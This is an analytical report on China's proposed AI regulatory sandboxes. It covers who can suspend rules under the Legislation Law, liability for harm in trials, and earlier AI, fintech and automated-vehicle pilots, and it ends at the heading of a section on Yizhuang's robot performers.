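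The company in the trial often did not build the model. Yao observes that no country makes model developers bear unlimited liability for what others do with their models, and that most liability falls on the maker of the final product. One reason is that anyone can download an open model and alter it, which makes it hard to trace a later problem back to the developer. A sandbox for products fits this division of responsibility, but it leaves the model's developer out of the trial.

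AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user with little supervision, make it harder to separate sectors. One instruction might lead an agent to book a hospital appointment, pay for it and tell the patient's employer. Health, finance and employment officials would each have an interest in part of this. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University who spoke at the same forum as Pissarides, said researchers had examined 3,984 add-on "skills" for the agent software OpenClaw and found security problems in 36.8% of them. Xue wanted regulators to focus less on what AI systems write and more on what they do, with technical limits on agents' permissions and monitoring from start to finish.

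Some risks also arise before there is a product to try out, as they did in the American testing incidents.

The life-cycle standards would presumably deal with these models, applying in every industry from data and training onwards, while the sandboxes handled particular uses. This division is sensible because a hospital trial is poorly suited to testing whether a model can break into computers, but it can show whether patients fail to mention kidney problems, which is hard to find out in a laboratory. Chen's proposed monitoring platform could add a view across sectors.

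The existing standards don't yet go that far. HSF Kramer lists 16 standards and practice guides from the national cybersecurity committee that apply to AI. Seven concern labelling or detecting AI-made content, and five protect biometric or vehicle data. The other four cover data annotation, training data, the basic security of generative AI services and emergency response. None of the titles mentions dangerous capabilities or containing a model during a test. The list is a selection, and the broader safety framework that the committee updated in September 2025 may lead to standards on these subjects. But the reply depends on standards that China hasn't written yet, and on somebody checking that laboratories follow them before release, when the filing system doesn't apply.

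The NDRC could also set up a sandbox for general-purpose models, which Xinhua's version of the announcement would allow. A simpler step would be to require that serious faults found in a trial be reported to both the model's developer and the regulators of other industries that use the model. Otherwise the hospital could correct the medical assistant while the same fault kept producing bad leases.

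## Who can suspend a rule in China and who answers for harm in a trial

The medical assistant's trial depends on somebody lifting the ban on automatic prescriptions. In China, the body that made a rule, or one above it, generally has the power to lift it. The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) ranks the kinds of rule. The constitution ranks highest, followed by laws, which the national legislature or its Standing Committee passes. Administrative regulations from the State Council, China's cabinet, rank below laws but above both local regulations and the rules of ministries and local governments.

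| Kind of norm | Who makes it | Who can relax it | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | The same two bodies, by suspending parts of it for a set time and scope | 10, 16 |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | The State Council, in the same way | 72, 79 |
| Ministry rule | One ministry, or several jointly | The ministries that issued it, by amending it; the State Council can also change or annul it | 91, 92, 108 |
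| Local regulation | Provincial or city people's congress | The congress that passed it, within the limits of national law | 80–82 |
| Special economic zone regulation | Congress of the city or province that contains the zone | The same congress, which can also depart from national law inside the zone | 84, 101 |

### Suspending a national law

Article 16 gives the legislature a sandbox-like power to suspend some provisions of a law on a specific matter, for a set period and within a set scope. If the trial proves workable, the legislature must promptly revise the law. If it is too early to revise the law, the legislature can extend the trial or restore the suspended provisions. Article 79 lets the State Council suspend parts of its own regulations in much the same way, but without a duty to revise them afterwards.

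Bills normally go through three meetings of the Standing Committee, but a narrow bill with broad support can pass after one. The same rules apply to decisions on legal questions, so the procedure can be fairly quick. The Standing Committee is unlikely to vote on every chatbot, so it would have to approve a class of trials and let a regulator choose the firms. Article 15 forbids a body with delegated power from passing that power on, so the decision would probably need to name the regulator.

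Suspending a provision also leaves a gap, which officials fill with temporary rules. 黄喆 (2024), in *论授权暂时调整法律适用中的试验性规范*, found several weaknesses in these rules, including unclear authority to write them and a lack of procedure. The 2023 amendment to the Legislation Law did not deal with the problem. In the medical trial, the temporary rule would require a doctor to check each renewal within a day. If nobody knew who had authority to set that deadline, the hospital could not be sure that meeting it was enough.

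### What the NDRC and the ministries could do alone

The Legislation Law has no article on suspending ministry rules, but a ministry can amend its own rules. It could add a clause that exempts sandbox participants from a requirement, approve the change at a ministerial meeting and publish it by order. This is the easiest way to grant real relief, and it suits AI because ministries wrote many of the AI rules.

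Article 91 limits what such a clause could do. A ministry cannot use its rules to reduce people's rights or its own statutory duties unless a higher norm provides a basis. For instance, if a law requires a regulator to inspect a product, the regulator cannot skip the inspection just because the product is in a sandbox.

The NDRC has no special authority over other ministries' rules, because Article 102 of the law's Chinese text gives all ministry rules equal force. The NDRC was one of seven departments that jointly issued the generative AI measures in 2023, so it would take part in amending them, but it could not waive the filing requirement alone. When a subject falls within the powers of several departments, Article 92 requires them to write a joint rule or ask the State Council for a regulation.

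Dividing the sandboxes by sector would therefore have a legal advantage, because one ministry acting alone could often relax the rule that is the main obstacle. 罗 and 洪 also doubt that one sandbox for all AI would work well, though their reason is that AI's uses vary. 吕 and colleagues recommend separate sandboxes for different fields, with measurable criteria for admission. The legal advantage would be smaller for AI agents that work across sectors, because several regulators would have to agree.

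The medical assistant could be subject to all three levels of national rule. Health regulators banned automatic prescriptions in their own 2022 rules, which they could amend. But the Physicians Law reserves medical practice for registered doctors. If renewing a prescription counts as practising medicine, only the national legislature could let software do it without a doctor. A State Council regulation requires scan-reading software to be registered, and a law protects patients' data.

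A company that asked for relief from all the rules would need decisions from the health regulators, the State Council and the legislature. The more modest trial in the previous section, which keeps device registration and data protection in place, might need only the health regulators' consent and the cyberspace regulator's agreement on when to file. To avoid conflict with the Physicians Law, the company could have a doctor approve each renewal before the patient receives the tablets, but this would lose much of the time saved.

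### Cities and special economic zones

An ordinary city has the most freedom where no national rule exists. Article 82 lets local legislatures act first on such matters, except those reserved for national laws. Once a national law or regulation takes effect, any conflicting local provision is void. Most cities can legislate only on a few subjects, such as urban management and environmental protection. A city sandbox can therefore deal with a product that no rule yet covers, but it has much less power over one that a national rule forbids.

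Hangzhou's draft regulation on the AI industry is subject to this limit. *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节* (每日商报, 2026) reported in August that the draft proposes protection from liability for open-source data, and flexible supervision that would moderately widen the fair use of copyrighted works for training, provided that it protected legitimate rights. The city can tell its officials to be lenient with AI companies, but copyright is governed by national law, so an illustrator whose drawings a company used without permission could still sue.

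Special economic zones have more freedom to depart from national rules. Article 84 lets the congress of a city such as Shenzhen make regulations for its zone under an authorisation from the National People's Congress. These regulations can differ from national laws and administrative regulations, and under Article 101 those differences take priority inside the zone. Shanghai has a similar power for its Pudong district, and Hainan province has one for its free trade port, but Beijing and Hangzhou do not.

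Even Shenzhen's power to suspend rules has limits. Its 1992 authorisation requires it to respect the basic principles of national laws and regulations. When it files a regulation, it must report each departure from those laws and regulations. The authorising body can annul a regulation that exceeds the authorisation, or withdraw the authorisation itself.

It is less clear whether a zone can adapt ministry rules, because Article 101 does not list them among the norms it can adapt. It would be odd if Shenzhen could depart from a law but not from a ministry's filing requirement, but a company would take a risk by relying on that argument. When a local regulation conflicts with a ministry rule and it is unclear which applies, the question goes to the State Council under Article 106. The State Council can decide for the local regulation itself, but if it favours the ministry rule, it must ask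 the Standing Committee to rule. Shenzhen would do better to get the cyberspace regulator's agreement before a trial began.

### The legal routes for a sandbox

The quickest way to create AI sandboxes would be a policy document from the State Council or a group of ministries. It could name a lead agency, set common admission procedures and tell officials to give advice. It could also ask officials to use their existing discretion over inspections and fines. But an ordinary policy document cannot override a law, so a company whose product is prohibited by law would still be acting illegally.

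Reform zones could also use experimental legislation to adapt national rules locally. 罗 and 洪 call this route "permissible" in their English abstract, but instead recommend a decision by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee, or a unified AI law that includes the sandbox. Either would give the sandbox legal force throughout the country. A local experiment would not help firms outside the zone and could leave them with different rules in every city.

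An AI law would provide the most durable basis, but it could take years. The State Council's legislative plan, published on 11 May, called for faster comprehensive legislation on AI (法治日报, 2026, *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法*). The plan also covered data, computing power, algorithms and important uses, so Wang's legislative promises in November largely repeated it. The Standing Committee's more cautious plan, published the same day, left AI among the projects that officials should research and draft, with deliberation only "as circumstances allow" (视情安排审议).

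Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told the newspaper that AI legislation should provide for sandboxes and tolerate honest mistakes. But Zhi also wants experience to come before the comprehensive law. *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), a shorter English version of the interview in China Daily, presents local legislation and regulatory pilots as groundwork for a national law. The process could become circular if sandboxes had to wait for the law and the law for evidence from sandboxes.

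A decision under Article 16 would avoid the problem. The Standing Committee could suspend a few specific provisions now, and legislators could use the results when they wrote the AI law. But somebody would first have to identify those provisions sector by sector. Trials that need only a change to a ministry's own rules would not require even this step.

### Expert drafts of the AI law

Chinese scholars have drafted their own versions of an AI law while the official one is in preparation. A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences produced an early one, available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). These drafts have no legal force, but legislators can borrow their wording and ideas.

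Zhejiang University presented a newer draft on 24 September 2026. 红星新闻 (2026), in *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布*, reported that the drafters had cut it from 174 articles to 99 and had visited more than 20 AI companies in Hangzhou, as well as leading internet firms. Scholars told 财新网 that the draft protected users' rights and addressed companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms. A sandbox could address some of those complaints, but 红星新闻 does not mention one in its long account of the draft.

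The draft's main idea is to match an AI system to its task. It grades what a system can do on four levels, from assisting a person to acting autonomously, and its reliability on another four, using qualities such as accuracy, resistance to errors and how easily a human can take over. It grades the task's impact on three levels, and anything that affects life or health counts as high-impact by default. Sun Xiaoxia, the law professor who presented the theory, argues that risk comes from a mismatch between these grades, not from the machine's power.

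This could give a sandbox a sensible entry test. The medical assistant works on a high-impact task with little help, so it would need a high reliability grade. If it fell just short, a trial with 500 patients and a supervising doctor could show whether it was ready. If its grade were much too low, the regulator could refuse the trial, or limit the software to reminders in line with Sun's suggestion to move weak systems to easier tasks instead of scrapping them.

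The draft also ties each assessment to a particular version, use and setting, and requires a new one when the system or task changes. Under this rule, a developer in a sandbox could not replace the underlying model halfway through a trial without another check. Sun acknowledges that important details are unsettled, including how to measure reliability and how an assessment would affect liability under existing law. For example, if a hospital used software that had passed, a court would have to decide whether the pass was evidence of proper care.

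### The difference between a fine and compensation

A sandbox can waive fines much more easily than compensation. A company owes a fine to the state, and the state can choose not to collect it. The Administrative Penalty Law already allows officials to waive the fine for a company that commits a first violation, causes only slight harm and corrects the fault in time. Compensation is owed to the injured person, and Article 11 of the Legislation Law reserves the basic civil system for national laws, so neither a ministry nor an ordinary city could cancel a patient's right to claim it.

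Suppose the medical assistant renews a prescription for a man whose kidneys have started to fail, and the checking doctor misses the error. The Civil Code would give him two main claims. Under Article 1218, the hospital pays if it or its staff were at fault. Under Article 1223, he could claim from either the manufacturer or the hospital if a defective medical device harmed him, and a hospital that pays can recover the money from the responsible manufacturer. For this second claim, he would have to prove the defect and that it caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

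His position would be weaker if the part of the software that renews prescriptions did not count as a medical device or any other product. The general rule in Article 1165 would then apply, and he would usually have to prove that the company was at fault, which is difficult for a patient who has no access to the software. Even under product law, a manufacturer has long been able to avoid liability by proving that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. A sandbox exists partly to find unknown defects, so companies would have good reason to try this defence.

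Suspending a rule could also make a patient's claim harder to prove without changing the law on compensation. Article 1222 of the Civil Code presumes that a hospital was at fault if it broke the rules on diagnosis and treatment. While the ban on automatic prescriptions is in force, a patient can rely on that presumption against a hospital that lets software issue them. If the sandbox suspends the ban, the hospital no longer breaks a rule by doing so, and the patient may have to prove fault some other way. If the sandbox only waived the fine, the rule and the presumption would remain in place.

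The temporary rules in a sandbox therefore matter to patients as well as hospitals. If the deadline for the doctor's check were a binding rule on treatment, missing it could again create a presumption of fault. If it were only a term in the company's trial plan, the patient would have a weaker argument.

### Exemptions, consent and insurance

Some scholars want to go beyond fines and protect companies from part of their liability. *实验主义治理* (徐, 2026), a study of governing AI through experiments, proposes different protection for two kinds of trial. In a technical test, a company that followed its registered plan and stayed within the risk limits would not be liable for unexpected technical errors. When a company tried out a product in actual use, the exemption would cover only slight harm caused by the technology's inherent limits. Companies would remain liable for serious harm they caused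 deliberately or through gross negligence.

To qualify, a company would have to file a detailed risk assessment before the trial, carry out its safety plan, report regularly to the government and accept outside supervision. These conditions would reward careful companies and give regulators useful information. But the proposal leaves a large gap between slight harm and gross negligence. The man with failing kidneys was seriously harmed, perhaps by an ordinary programming mistake, and 徐's exemption does not clearly cover his case. The article also does not distinguish between protection from fines and protection from compensation claims. 张 urged China to define sandbox participants' liability clearly.

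徐 combines the exemption with strong consent rules. Companies would have to explain the trial in plain language, obtain separate or written consent for high-risk trials, and let people leave at any time without giving a reason. Participants could also check whether the company was following its plan. 徐 warns that participants in experiments often get simplified risk warnings and less time to decide.

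However, consent would not free the medical company from paying for an injury. Article 506 of the Civil Code voids any contract term that excludes liability for physical injury, even if the patient read and signed it. It also voids terms that exclude liability for property damage caused deliberately or through gross negligence. A tenant who joined the trial of the letting software might therefore be able to waive a claim for a small, careless error in the lease, although other rules protect consumers from unfair standard terms. Consent cannot bind people outside the trial, such as a pedestrian near a delivery robot.

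An exemption would shift the cost of an accident away from the company. Suppose the kidney injury costs a million yuan in treatment and lost earnings. If the company has to pay, it can budget 2,000 yuan for each of the 500 patients in the trial. If the company is exempt, the injured patient bears the whole million or turns to public health insurance. The company would also have less reason to prevent further injuries.

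There is little evidence that sandboxes benefit the wider public. *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025) reviewed the decade since Britain opened its financial sandbox and found evidence that sandboxes helped the firms inside them. The available studies did not establish whether the resulting innovation helped the public or how sandboxes had affected regulation more broadly. That makes it hard to justify leaving injured users to bear the losses from trials. Supporters could reply that new products may eventually help many people, and that a small company might not dare to test one if a single claim could ruin it. Dai Xin, a law professor at Peking University, takes a more cautious approach in the 法治日报 interview, pairing room for trial and error with social protection that maintains public trust.

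Insurance would address the small company's problem more fairly than an exemption. China's rules for road tests of automated vehicles already require accident cover, or an equivalent guarantee, of at least five million yuan per vehicle. A medical sandbox could require similar cover before it admitted the first patient. If the premium was too high for a small company, the government could pay part of it, so that taxpayers shared the cost instead of leaving it with the injured patient. Insurers might refuse to cover a product with no safety record, but a regulator should treat that as a reason to start with fewer patients or a less dangerous drug.

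Cover is only useful if people can prove their claims. 徐 points out that harm from an algorithm may be hidden or appear late, and that gathering evidence can be slow and expensive for an individual. The article suggests specialist judges, clear rules on who must prove what, and mediation for small technical disputes. A sandbox also has an advantage here, because the company already keeps detailed records for the regulator. The admission terms could require the company to give an injured patient the records of their case, including which version of the model renewed the prescription and when the doctor checked it.

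## Earlier Chinese pilot zones and sector trials

China has run AI pilots since 2019. Few let companies do anything the law forbade, so the question of who pays for an injured patient rarely came up. In some pilots, a ministry picked a city, gave it a national title and expected it to build its AI industry. In others, a regulator supervised a particular product, such as a bank's lending software or a self-driving car. The NDRC's planned sandboxes could follow either model, which would offer companies very different things.

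### Pilots in chosen places

| Programme | Lead body | Dates | Number | What participants get | Relief from rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI innovation and development pilot zones | Ministry of Science and Technology | February 2019 to November 2021 | 18 | A national title, policy support and mostly local money | No general exemption |
| AI application pilot areas | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | 2019 to 2022 | 11 | A national title and support for using AI in industry | No general exemption |
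| National AI application test bases | NDRC, with other departments and local governments | Since 2025 | At least five under way by June 2026 | Shared computing power, data, models and test equipment | No general exemption |

The Ministry of Science and Technology named Beijing its first AI pilot zone in February 2019 and Shanghai its second in May. It published entry rules only in August, in its *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* (2019). In principle, a city needed a core AI industry worth more than 5 billion yuan and related industries worth more than 20 billion. It also needed AI researchers, data centres and a special local fund for AI. The city wrote a plan, the provincial government reviewed it, and experts chosen by the ministry assessed it. Admitted cities had to report to the ministry every December.

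The ministry wanted about 20 zones by 2023. *The timeline and key priorities for establishing China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, an appendix with each zone's starting date, lists 18, the last three of which joined in November 2021. A few weeks later, a vice-minister counted 17, according to Xinhua's *17 AI pilot zones built in China* (2021). The lower count may exclude Deqing, the only county on the list.

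Under the guidelines, the ministry will provide support "through policies and resources," but local governments should increase their own investment. Each zone should also try out policies in areas such as open data, intellectual property, security management and tax. The guidelines do not exempt anyone from national rules or allow cities to grant exemptions. A pilot zone could, for instance, pay a hospital to use diagnostic software, but its status would not allow it to lift the ban on automatic prescriptions.

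The guidelines' one unusually good idea for regulators was to run long-term social experiments recording how AI changes people's behaviour, jobs and incomes. In September 2020, the ministry replaced them with a revised version that put more emphasis on solving scientific problems and bringing AI to market.

The industry ministry's application pilot areas focus on getting businesses to use AI. The first three were Pudong in Shanghai, Shenzhen, and a joint area in Jinan and Qingdao. Xinhua reported five more in February 2021, in Beijing, Tianjin, Hangzhou, Guangzhou and Chengdu. The ministry added Changsha in 2022, according to the Hunan Provincial Government's *MIIT Approves Changsha to Establish National AI Innovation and Application Pilot Zone* (2022). Nanjing and Wuhan brought the total to 11.

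In its pilot zone plan, Nanjing aimed to have five AI industrial parks, 100 key AI companies and more than 50 billion yuan in revenue from the core AI industry by 2025. The city also promised to explore "inclusive and prudent" policies and try them before other places did, but that is much harder to check than a revenue target.

Once a city has a pilot title, it or its province can also be chosen for further pilots. In May 2026, the industry ministry started its trial of AI ethics reviews in the provinces that already had application pilot areas, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

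The science ministry had meanwhile begun to organise pilots by use as well as by place. In August 2022, Xinhua reported the ministry's first ten "demonstration scenarios", which included ports, mines, courts, medical diagnosis and automated driving. Pilot zones and local science departments nominated projects, and the ministry promised to publicise those that met its standard. The scheme divided AI into fields, as Wang's sandbox plan would, but it aimed to produce examples for others to copy. Projects did not have to conflict with a rule to qualify, and the scheme offered no obvious help to companies whose products did.

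### The NDRC's test bases

The NDRC's own programme covers the stage between the laboratory and widespread use. Liu, in *Multiple regions across the country launch construction of national AI application pilot*, reported in November 2025 that the commission had started test bases that year in fields including manufacturing, health care and transport. According to 证券时报, Jiang Yi promised in July 2026 to speed up the programme, in the same remarks that addressed the AI law.

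The bases have become quite specialised. Henan province is building one for medicine and one for farming, and Beijing also plans a base, according to Huanqiu's *拼抢新赛道!2026年各地拓展“人工智能+”有何新动向?* (2026). In June 2026, Nanjing opened a base for the steel industry that will build datasets, models and testing platforms, according to The Standard's *China launches national AI pilot base for steel industry*.

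Construction of a base for industrial software began in Jinan the same month. GMT8 Press' *National artificial intelligence test base landed in Jinan* (2026) compares the base to a driving school. Companies first run their software in a simulated workshop, in effect a technical sandbox, using shared data and computing power. They take it into a real factory only when it performs well enough. This saves each company from building its own production line for testing.

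Joining a base can resemble bidding for work. The base for mobile devices in Dongguan, a manufacturing city in the south, invited companies and research institutes to propose solutions for 26 projects, including AI phones, drones and circuit-board design. *国家人工智能应用中试基地（移动终端方向）2026年“揭榜挂帅”项目公告* (2026) requires applicants to have sound finances and no serious violations in the past three years, and states that selection does not guarantee a contract. The company that runs the base is looking for partners, so it has reason to favor useful products over those that raise regulatory questions.

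The National Energy Administration, China's energy regulator, has tried a simpler way to give AI companies access to real settings. In 2026, it published 51 "high-value scenarios", such as using AI to draft and assess plans for the electricity grid. An energy company willing to open one of these settings forms a team with an AI supplier and applies to become a pilot. Provincial energy departments and the headquarters of state energy companies can each nominate up to ten projects. The most important permission here comes from the owner of the grid or power station. It removes a real obstacle for a small AI company, but it does not change what the law allows the software to do.

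### Financial technology

The People's Bank of China, the central bank, began the country's first sandbox-style trials in Beijing in December 2019. It announced the first six projects in January 2020. They included loans for small businesses, a system that used sensors to track goods pledged for credit, and an app that turned a phone into a card terminal. In April the central bank extended the scheme to six more places, including Shanghai and Shenzhen, and in June Beijing added 11 projects. The national total had passed 100 by the end of 2022, but far fewer projects had completed their trials.

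A bank or other licensed institution applies to enter, often with a technology company as its partner. It submits a declaration explaining what the product does, why it is lawful, what could go wrong, and how the firm would handle complaints, compensate customers and withdraw the product. The central bank publishes the declaration for comment before registering the project, so customers can read the compensation plan before they join. This is a useful precedent for the medical assistant's 500 patients.

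During the trial, real customers use the product while the firm monitors it and reports to the regulator. The central bank issued three technical standards in October 2020, on testing, security and risk monitoring. In *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues cite finance and automated driving as examples of a wider Chinese pattern in which local experiments lead to national standards. In finance this happened within a year, before most of the projects could have produced much evidence. The early standards therefore probably deal more with how to run a trial than with what the trials had found.

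The scheme gives firms very little regulatory relief. The central bank requires every project to comply with existing laws and rules as a minimum, so a company cannot use the trial to do something illegal. Participating companies do get supervisory advice and some assurance that officials have looked at the product. 张 notes that firms in China's financial sandbox pay particular attention to entry criteria, project eligibility and whether they will be exempt from liability.

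A firm leaves the trial after its results are assessed. If the product worked, it continues under normal supervision. Otherwise, the firm withdraws it, as it promised in its declaration. But a successful product was already legal when the trial began, so leaving gives the firm no new right to sell it. This may be one reason so many more projects had entered than completed.

Hong Kong, which has its own legal system, has run a sandbox for generative AI in finance since 2024. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, chose 15 projects from more than 40 proposals in December 2024 and 27 from more than 60 in October 2025. Later that October, it published a report on the first group with practical advice for other banks. The securities, insurance and pension regulators joined in March 2026 (HKMA, SFC, IA and MPFA, *Joint Circular on the Expansion of Generative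 Artificial Intelligence Sandbox*, 2026). In August, the expanded scheme accepted 36 projects from nearly 100 proposals, with a focus on AI agents that carry out tasks such as opening accounts and processing insurance claims (HKMA, *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox++*). The scheme combines a technical sandbox with regulatory advice. Participants run trials in a secure computing centre and get free computing power, technical support and regulators' guidance for six to eight months, then submit a final report. The circular contains no offer to waive rules, and a firm that wants to use its product afterwards must follow the usual procedures.

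### The vehicle-safety sandbox

In April 2022, the market regulator and four other departments announced a sandbox for vehicle safety. 张 says this formally introduced regulatory sandboxes to China's car industry. The scheme covers new technologies such as automated driving, systems that sense a car's surroundings, and software updates sent over the internet.

Under the vehicle scheme, a carmaker volunteers new technology for deeper safety testing, usually after it has begun selling the vehicle. This differs from a sandbox that lets a product onto the market. The company applies, the regulator assesses the application, and the two agree on tests. The company then reports the results and leaves the scheme. The stated purpose is to help companies find problems, improve designs and reduce risks.

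The sandbox again offers little regulatory relief. The company gets technical advice and a chance to correct a fault early, but it must still meet the ordinary safety rules and recall dangerous cars. If a braking system sometimes mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, for example, the carmaker could test the fault on a closed track with the regulator's experts and correct the software before it causes a crash. But the market regulator also orders recalls, and a company that enters the sandbox may be giving it evidence for one. The companies with the most worrying faults may therefore prefer to stay out.

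This scheme could be useful for AI products that are already on sale, unlike a sandbox that only dealt with applications to launch new ones. The medical assistant's developer, for instance, could use it to help find out why the software misses some patients with kidney problems.

### Automated vehicles on public roads

Road tests of automated vehicles have come closest to a full regulatory sandbox. China issued national rules for these tests in 2018 and revised them in 2021. Under both versions, a company first tests its vehicle on a closed site. It then applies to the local authorities to drive on chosen public roads, with a person on board who can take over. By August 2024, the police had issued 16,000 test plates and local governments had opened 32,000 kilometres of road for testing.

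The 2021 revision added a stage called demonstration use, in which the vehicle can carry passengers or goods. Road tests follow set routes at set times, so they show little about how a vehicle deals with the public. To enter the new stage, a company must have driven at least 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres in automated mode in the same area, with no traffic violations and no at-fault accidents.

Companies also complained about having to repeat tests when they moved to a new region. The 2021 rules partly solved this by letting them reuse results for common test items. The mutual recognition Wang promised in November 2026 could do the same for other kinds of AI. It would work best for results that don't depend on location, such as whether a car stops at a red light. A test on dry roads in Guangzhou is much weaker evidence of how a car will drive on ice in Harbin, so a city would take a risk by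 automatically accepting both kinds of result.

A test plate does not allow a carmaker to sell automated cars, so in November 2023 four ministries announced a pilot for market access and road use, covering cars that can drive themselves in certain conditions. A carmaker applies in a consortium with the company that will use the vehicles, with the support of the city where they will run. In June 2024, the ministries selected nine consortia, including groups led by BYD, Chang'an and NIO.

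In the first part of the trial, the carmaker has to show that its design, testing and safety management are good enough for the industry ministry to approve the model. In the second, the approved cars can run on specified roads, and the user company monitors them and reports accidents. The trial also has rules for suspending a vehicle or removing a participant. Because approval comes first, the regulator can stop a weak product before it reaches the public, which an agreement to waive fines would not allow.

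Regulatory relief is more substantial for vehicles than for finance. Under vehicle-approval rules in force since 2019, the industry ministry can exempt a new technology from conditions that the technology cannot meet, and can limit the exemption by time and area. A health regulator would need a similar power to run the medical assistant's trial this way.

In December 2025, about 18 months after the ministries had chosen the nine consortia, the industry ministry approved the first two models, one from Chang'an and one from Arcfox, a brand owned by the Beijing carmaker BAIC. The Chang'an car can drive itself in a single lane in heavy traffic at up to 50 kilometres an hour on certain expressways in Chongqing. The Arcfox can do so at up to 80 kilometres an hour on certain expressways in Beijing. Police in both cities issued the first plates later that month. The cars went to the user companies,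 not to private buyers, so the approvals only allowed the road trial to begin.

The authorities were stricter about informal trials. In March 2025, three students died when a Xiaomi car crashed shortly after its driver-assistance system had been in control. The following month, the industry ministry told carmakers to stop using ordinary customers to test new driving functions and to stop exaggerating what the functions could do. A company that sends an unfinished feature to 10,000 drivers is also running an experiment, but without an entry test, limits on which roads can be used or an agreed procedure for stopping. Formal sandboxes are more credible when regulators also prevent companies from testing this way.

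### What the pilots achieved

Officials usually report figures such as the number of projects, licence plates or companies in a pilot. These figures don't show how much the pilot itself caused. Chinese AI has grown quickly since 2019, and Beijing would have gained many AI companies even if the science ministry hadn't named it a pilot zone.

Economists try to separate the two using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in pilot cities with the change elsewhere over the same period. They apply it to the science ministry's zones because the zones started on different dates. Suppose a pilot city goes from 1,000 AI patents a year to 1,600, while another city goes from 100 to 130. Annual patents have grown by 60 per cent in the pilot city and 30 per cent in the other, so the pilot's estimated effect is a gain of 30 percentage points.

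That conclusion is right only if the two cities would have grown at the same rate without the pilot. This is hard to believe, because the ministry's entry rules favored cities with large AI industries, good universities and local governments willing to spend money. Each of these could make AI grow faster even without a pilot. Studies often check whether the cities grew at similar rates beforehand, but this does not rule out that the ministry picked cities where growth was about to speed up.

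The problem is common in Chinese policy experiments. In *Policy Experimentation in China* (2021), the economists Shaoda Wang and David Yang examined 633 policy experiments of all kinds since 1980. They found that more than 80 per cent favoured economically stronger places. Local politicians also put extra resources into making the experiments succeed, and the rest of the country could not match this when a policy became national. The central government did not fully allow for either effect when it judged the results. Results from an AI sandbox in a rich district with eager officials could mislead the central government in the same way.

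A fairer comparison would be between early zones and cities that joined later. Jinan became a zone in January 2020 and Changsha in March 2021, so Changsha could show roughly how a suitable city developed without the title during those 14 months. But 14 months is little time for a new policy to work, and the period includes the start of the pandemic. Changsha's officials may also have spent more on AI to improve their chances of selection, which would make the effect of Jinan's title look smaller than it was.

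Another option would be to compare cities just above the 5-billion-yuan industry threshold with cities just below it. Those cities should be fairly similar, but with only 18 zones, too few would be near the threshold for a reliable answer. The threshold was also only one of several conditions.

The two ministries' programmes also overlap, since all of the industry ministry's 11 pilot areas except Nanjing's are in cities that the science ministry chose. If AI companies in Chengdu became more productive, a researcher would struggle to tell whether the cause was the industry ministry's programme, the science ministry's or an unrelated local subsidy.

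Even a perfect estimate would be of limited use for the NDRC's sandbox plan, because it would measure the effect of money, data and prestige, not the effect of relaxing rules.

The trials of financial products and vehicles provide more relevant evidence, but they also have a selection problem. Regulators admit firms that look capable, and those firms choose products they expect to pass. The approved Chang'an and Arcfox cars operate at limited speeds on suitable roads, so a good safety record there would not show that they could handle a crowded street. 张 recommends regular assessment by an independent body and a professional safety audit at the end of each trial. This would improve on relying mainly on the firm's report and the judgment of the regulator that admitted it.

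A lottery would help with selection bias. Suppose 60 companies apply to a medical sandbox, 20 meet the safety conditions and the regulator has room for ten. It could admit ten at random and follow the other ten under the normal rules. Ten companies in each group would still be a small sample, and the regulator would sometimes have to turn away the most promising product. But if the companies in the sandbox got safe products to patients a year earlier, it would be much harder to say that they had been better companies from the start.

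### What the November plan shares with earlier pilots

The NDRC could most easily model the sandboxes on its test bases. It already works with local governments and other departments on these, and Xinhua's phrase "support the building of" would fit that arrangement. A company might get computing power, medical data and an introduction to a hospital. Nobody would have to suspend a rule, so such a sandbox could open fairly soon. But the medical assistant still could not renew a prescription, and rich cities would again be the most likely hosts.

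The vehicle-access pilot matches ifeng's version of the announcement more closely. The ministries that controlled the rules ran it, and a successful company could get permission to put a new kind of product on the road. A similar approach in medicine could test the assistant on simulated patients at a test base, then in the trial with 500 real ones. If that went well, the regulator could approve the software for one drug at certain hospitals and expand the approval later.

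The first approvals for automated cars came about two years after the ministries announced the vehicle-access pilot and more than seven years after the first national rules for road tests. If the health regulator opened a sandbox in mid-2027 and moved at the pilot's pace, it would grant its first limited approvals in the second half of 2029, about a year before the Five-Year Plan ends.

The financial trials suggest a way for the NDRC to meet its commitment sooner, though companies would get less from it. A regulator could admit dozens of projects, publish their plans and supervise them carefully without changing any rule. Customers would get better information and companies would get advice. That might be enough for a company whose product is already legal, but the maker of the medical assistant would also need the health regulator to change a rule.

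## The city AI sandboxes of 2026

Some Chinese cities already had AI sandboxes when the NDRC announced its plan. The best-known comparison of them is Yang Jinhui's August 2026 commentary in Economic Daily, republished by 中金在线. The schemes it compares, in Beijing, Guangzhou and Chengdu, have little in common, though Yang presented them as three approaches to the same task.

| Step | Yizhuang, Beijing | Guangzhou | Chengdu |
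|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Application, then review by officials and specialists | Automatic for one-person companies | No procedure announced |
| Trial | Approved plan, with live monitoring of every show | Ordinary business, usually for a year | No procedure announced |
| Relief | Permission to perform commercially before getting a licence | Few on-site inspections and no fine for a first violation | A general principle of leniency |
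| Exit | Joint review, then a performance licence | Apparently a return to normal supervision | No procedure announced |
| Known participants | Four companies | No public count | None |

Local sandboxes predate 2026. In 2024, Chongqing's market regulator told its offices to "observe more and intervene less" when they dealt with new kinds of business, but to remain strict on food, medicines, product quality and special equipment. The Yizhuang scheme is much more specific than Chongqing's instructions.

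### Robot and digital performers in Yizhuang

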